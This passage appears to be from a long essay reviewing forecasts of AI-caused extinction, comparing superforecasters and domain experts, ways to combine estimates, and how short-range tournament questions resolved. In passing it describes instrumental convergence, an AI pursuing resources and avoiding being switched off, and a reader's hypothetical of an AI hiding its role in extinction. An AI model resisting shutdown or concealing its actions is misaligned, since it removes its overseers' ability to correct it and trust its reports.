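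Tournament participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of experts by reciprocal score, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the future, this is a reason to believe the lower estimates.

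This reason is weak, though. The top fifth of experts was five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may just mean that they are a small social group who talk to each other a lot. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. An expert who already agrees with the superforecasters will probably also find it easier to guess their views.

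A reader made a more basic objection. He argued that a question may be impossible to predict if nobody can imagine a fair way to judge the answer, and that reciprocal scoring can't fix this even if it works well on questions that somebody can judge. He asked who would take the census to check that fewer than 5,000 people were left, and how they would know that AI was responsible, especially if the AI was hiding it.

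He is right that forecasters can agree about a question that has no answer. Reciprocal scoring would have produced a median even for a question about an undetectable god. But the extinction question has an answer, because the number of people alive in 2100 is a fact whether or not anyone counts them. We can estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, even though the impact might also leave no one to judge the forecast.

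The objection about causes is better. If a terrorist uses an AI to design a virus, or automated weapons start a war that ends in a nuclear exchange, two people could expect exactly the same events and disagree about whether AI caused them. The organisers had a similar difficulty with judging whether AGI had arrived, and left that decision to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or, if he was unavailable, to five experts on his work. But forecasters didn't have to assign blame when estimating the chance of extinction from any cause, and the experts' median there was still six times the superforecasters', so confusion about causes can't be the main reason they disagreed.

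Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, present the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring on topics where such scoring is difficult. They argue that it could be worth using even if it improved forecasts only modestly and only one to five years ahead. This is much easier to defend than the claim that the method can determine whether 0.38% or 3% is the right estimate for 2100.

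### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100, and found that the median answer changed by a factor of roughly a million depending on how it asked. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When the institute asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million, or one in 30 million according to another account of the survey.

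The survey changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell which affected the answers. One reader thought that people associate percentages with events such as elections and odds with events such as lotteries, and that many who mean "possible but extremely unlikely" will write down whatever number sounds like that. Another suspected the examples and proposed testing this by pairing low-probability examples with percentages and more ordinary ones with odds.

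An employee of the institute, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee thought it probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed, but replied that an effect smaller than a factor of a million could still be large.

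If asking for percentages rather than odds raised the experts' answers by only a factor of ten, and didn't affect the superforecasters', that would more than account for the eightfold gap on AI. There is no direct evidence that this happened. The superforecasters were evidently willing to write very small percentages, since the largest of their non-zero answers on AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the smallest. One reader suspected that the experts, by contrast, said things like 6% because it sounded right. The institute could have tested this by asking half of each group for odds, but it hadn't spent much time on this framing effect when it designed the tournament.

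## When to trust superforecasters, experts or one's own judgement

Even if the forecasters were competent and understood the question, someone who thinks the risk is much higher than they do has to decide how far to move toward their estimate. Alexander asked whether anyone is allowed to look at results like the XPT's and say "yeah, okay, but I disagree". He compared such a person to an airline passenger who offers to land the plane instead of the pilot, and also brought up people who think NASA faked the moon landings. One reader replied that of course Alexander was allowed to disagree, and that the question was whether it was a good idea.

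### Pilots, stock-pickers and cranks

Many readers disliked the comparison. One pointed out that pilots land 30 to 40 million flights a year and only a few go wrong. Another suggested, as a rule of thumb, that if someone does something successfully five times a day and anyone can easily check that it worked, you aren't better at it than they are unless you do it at least a tenth as often. No extinction forecaster could have such a record of frequent, easily checked successes.

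This is a good objection to the comparison, but it helps Alexander less than it seems to, because the lack of feedback weakens both the forecasters' claim to know the answer and his own. If nobody on board has ever landed this kind of plane, the passenger has less reason to defer to the pilot, but no reason to think he would land it better himself.

Another reader compared the experts with stock-pickers instead. Jim Cramer, who picks stocks on American television, presumably knows a lot about the market, but according to this reader his picks do no better than chance. The reader admitted that stock-picking is a special case, because if one picker were reliably right, investors would copy him until prices moved and his advantage disappeared. Forecasts of extinction don't lose their accuracy this way. Besides, most people who ignore Cramer shouldn't pick their own stocks either, but should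 buy an index fund and so accept the combined judgement of everyone else in the market. Alexander wanted permission to reject the median of a large group of forecasters, which is probably the nearest equivalent to an index fund when forecasting extinction.

Several readers objected that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or so. One recalled that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, strongly doubted that anyone could predict more than a few years ahead. Another suspected that superforecasters do well partly because they are reluctant to predict sudden big changes, which are rare. This reader thought that cranks, who always predict big changes and are usually wrong, were worth listening to because they are occasionally right, and asked Alexander to keep making such predictions.

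A reader offered the example of Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus but in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs. But Rutherford was one of the best experts on the subject, so the example counts against experts too. It is also easy to remember the disasters that respectable people missed and forget those that cranks wrongly predicted. One sceptical reader claimed to have already lived through half a dozen predicted ends of the world.

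The short track record gives some reason to raise the superforecasters' figure. Being unsure about a very small probability tends to push it up, because it can't go below zero. Someone who thinks 0.38% is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low should average 0.038% and 3.8%, which gives about 1.9%, still far below 33%.

Some readers thought Alexander should have moved much further. A commenter elsewhere made the best case for this, saying that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to move a group of smart people with good records, it probably isn't an exception. The commenter added that the people making the argument may be poor judges of it, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right about AI, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting a mistake. The organiser of ACX Tokyo, a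 group that met to discuss Alexander's essay, similarly found it suspicious that AI safety appeals so much to introverts, who can save the world by doing maths in their bedrooms.

One of Alexander's readers argued that most people also have a hidden reason to play down the risk, because if they accepted it they might feel obliged to change careers.

Deferring can also mean raising one's estimate. The reader who raised his because of the experts' 87% forecast for AGI suspected that they believed their own hype, but he couldn't ignore a number that high unless he thought the whole field was delusional. This seems a sensible way to treat a source one considers biased but not worthless.

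### Checking the arguments

One reader thought that people can sometimes check an argument themselves, without being experts, instead of deciding whom to trust. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, this reader's local health officials said that about 0.01% of cases were fatal. By then, 0.4% of the population of Bergamo, in Italy, had died of Covid. The number of infected people can't be larger than the population, so the fatality rate there had to be at least 0.4%, or 40 times the official figure.

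The reader thought one argument about AI, instrumental convergence, was nearly as solid. It holds that a system with almost any goal will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as getting resources and not being switched off. The reader would therefore ignore any forecast that depended on denying it, but admitted that most arguments about AI aren't this solid. The sceptical superforecasters also had several reasons for their low estimates, so refuting one would leave the others. Another reader complained that mistaken experts sound exactly like correct ones to a non-expert.

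Someone else justified disagreeing with the experts by saying they had been slowly raising their estimates of AI risk for a decade. If this trend is predictable, there's no point in waiting for it. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone who says 3% but expects to say 10% in five years should say 10% now. The logic is fine, but the trend isn't very reliable. The XPT superforecasters became more sceptical about AI during the tournament, and the concerned group in the institute's follow-up study ended with a lower estimate than it started with.

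Other readers didn't want to give a number. One, who had earlier asked who would take the census, thought Alexander could call the question unpredictable instead of lowering either his estimate or his opinion of the experts. Another thought that people can't reason statistically about something that has never happened, and should instead ask what follows from the current situation.

This is a reasonable objection to very precise estimates. But somebody deciding whether to pay for AI safety research has to act as if the risk is above or below some level, even if they never write it down. And if no number is justified, Alexander also has to give up his 33%.

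### Acting on one estimate and reporting another

Alexander's compromise was to act on the outside view while still telling people his inside-view estimate. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to Alexander's 33% and the experts' 3%, and averages them to get 18%. If Alexander had already done the same averaging and announced 18% instead of 33%, the reader would average 18% with 3% and get 10.5%. The reader's estimate would fall without any new evidence, because the experts would now have three quarters of the weight.

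This only works if people know which kind of number they are hearing, so it would be better to state both. It may also be hard to act on a belief one doesn't hold. One reader was reminded of the nocebo effect, in which patients who expect a medicine to harm them feel worse after taking it. Another thought the two views shouldn't be kept apart. Alexander should ask how AI differs from the ordinary cases where experts are right, and use the answer to decide how far to defer. That is probably a better way to decide what to believe, but it doesn't prevent double counting.

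For some decisions the disagreement hardly matters, because someone who acted on the sceptics' numbers would still support much of what Alexander supports. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people equals about 30 million expected deaths. The superforecaster who listed twelve steps to extinction said all the sceptics in the follow-up study saw cause for concern, and thought the risk justified spending a lot on alignment, which is research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

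Risk estimates matter more for drastic measures. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander guessed that if the world paused AI development for 30 years, humanity would have about a 15% chance of destroying itself in some other way in that time. He put the risk from AI at 20% and thought the pause was probably still worth it, partly because it might reduce other dangers, such as dictatorship. Someone who put the risk from AI at 0.38% would have much less reason to want a pause.

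### How far to move

A person who has decided how much to trust a group still has to choose how to combine its estimate with their own. For example, if a reader thinks the risk is 20% and gives equal weight to a group that says 1%, averaging the probabilities gives 10.5%.

The reader could average the log odds instead. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

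√(4 × 99) ≈ 19.9

The combined odds are about 1 to 20, a probability of 4.8%. So two people who trust the group equally can reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of two.

| Estimates, equally weighted | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% and 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Alexander's 33% and the experts' 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Alexander's 33% and the superforecasters' 0.38% | 17% | 4.2% |

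Averaging probabilities makes sense for someone who thinks one side is right but can't tell which. The exact size of a low estimate then hardly matters, since a reader who starts at 20% ends up at about 10% even if the group says one in a million. Averaging log odds makes more sense for someone who thinks both sides are trying to measure the same thing and are each likely to be wrong by some factor. But it gives a single very confident person enormous influence. Combining 20% with one in a million this way gives about 0.05%, and combining 20% with zero gives zero.

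Equal weight is also generous to the reader, who is one person. If they averaged their own estimate with 88 superforecasters' estimates of 1%, they would get 1.2%. However, the superforecasters read the same background material and argued with each other, so they probably made some of the same mistakes and shouldn't count as 88 independent opinions. It isn't clear how many they should count as, but in this example that number matters more than whether the reader averages probabilities or log odds.

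### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament's shorter-range questions give some evidence about whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known. (The participant who counted 59 questions had presumably grouped some together.) The near-tie between superforecasters and experts holds even when the experts answer questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

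On AI, both groups expected too little progress, but the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
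| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes between two and four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the questions clearly aren't independent, because AI did better than expected on all four for much the same reason, the rapid improvement of language models. Counting them as one surprise gives a ratio of about 3 to 1.

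The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected more technological change of every kind, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate.

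Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but even they didn't clearly beat extending the trend. So there is a decent case for deferring to a crowd of forecasters, and it is much stronger than the case for deferring to any one of them.

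The institute found only near-zero correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't support anyone who hoped that the better forecasters would share their opinion. It also weakens the argument that the low extinction estimates are more credible because people who were good at predicting other forecasters' answers tended to give them, since people who were good at predicting events showed no such tendency.

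The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't mean they also underestimated the chance of extinction. Faster progress is mainly evidence about when AGI will arrive, and their median for extinction was still only 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. One of Alexander's readers inferred from that answer that they were about 75% sure AGI wouldn't come by then, and called this the most damning part of their predictions. Even if the reader was right, an AI winning a maths medal doesn't show that AGI would be far more dangerous than the superforecasters believed.

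The software engineer who joined the tournament through the blog, for example, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. He was then shocked by how capable ChatGPT was, but he lowered his estimate to between 2% and 2.5% because the language models he saw were capable without having dangerous goals of their own.

Still, it would be reasonable for the sceptics in the follow-up study to raise their estimates somewhat after these surprises. If AGI comes earlier, there are more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong. The sceptics also relied on a general assumption that the world changes slowly, which has just done badly on AI. But we can't work out from four benchmark results how much higher their estimates should be.

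The next large batch of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will by then have declared that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, since both groups expected this.

### Newer forecasts and Alexander's later views

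In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts roughly once a month from 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. This should be more useful than one big tournament for learning which experts to trust on AI, because their short-range forecasts will keep coming due. It won't settle the question about extinction, for the same reason the XPT's short-range questions didn't.

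In early 2024, Alexander wrote about a contest to predict the events of 2023. He warned that coming near the top in a single year is partly luck, and picked out a few forecasters with better evidence of skill, including Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, the combined forecast of Metaculus users, and possibly Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy. A reader noticed that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. So good forecasters don't all think the risk is tiny, though three examples can't outweigh the tournament's finding of no correlation.

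Wildeford later came first out of 2,975 people in another of these contests. In *Open Thread 419*, Alexander congratulated him and said he often relied on Wildeford's blog for his opinions on geopolitics. Alexander was deferring, in a fairly ordinary way, to someone with a good record on such questions.

He is less willing to defer about AI. By June 2026, in *My AI Opinions*, he put the chance that the first AIs beyond human control would want to eliminate humanity at 20%. He had answered a slightly different question with 33% in 2023, which suggests he had become less worried. He admitted he might be attached to 20% partly because it doesn't sound too high or too low. He mostly deferred to a group of AI forecasters on how soon AGI would arrive, and leaned towards their later dates partly for what he called "cowardly Outside View reasons".

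He said he knew he was ignorant about whether AI would turn out to be safe, but couldn't use the outside view to correct his estimate in either direction. Most alignment specialists were on one side, while ordinary people, ordinary AI experts and common sense were on the other, and he gave the two sides about equal weight.

Even if Alexander gave both sides equal weight, he could still have to move his estimate a long way up or slightly down, depending on how he averaged them. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI and hardly a typical alignment specialist, has put the risk of extinction above 90%. Averaging 90% with the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 45%, while averaging the log odds gives 16%.

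He faced the same problem that summer when he wrote *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), about language models that companies have adapted to make forecasts. He judged the best models too close to the best human forecasters to say which were better. When he asked two of the models how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres to enforce it, their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He had recently given a 40% chance that the two countries would agree to a well-designed pause before it was too late. That is a broader question, but not obviously by enough to explain the gap.

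Alexander decided that the treaty was outside what AI forecasters are good at predicting, and pointed out that AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI before. The XPT results support the second point. But whether two governments will sign a treaty depends on geopolitics as well as AI, and is much closer to the questions superforecasters practise on than human extinction is. He accepted that it was "a bad look" to write about people too stubborn to trust AI forecasters and then reject them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his own views.
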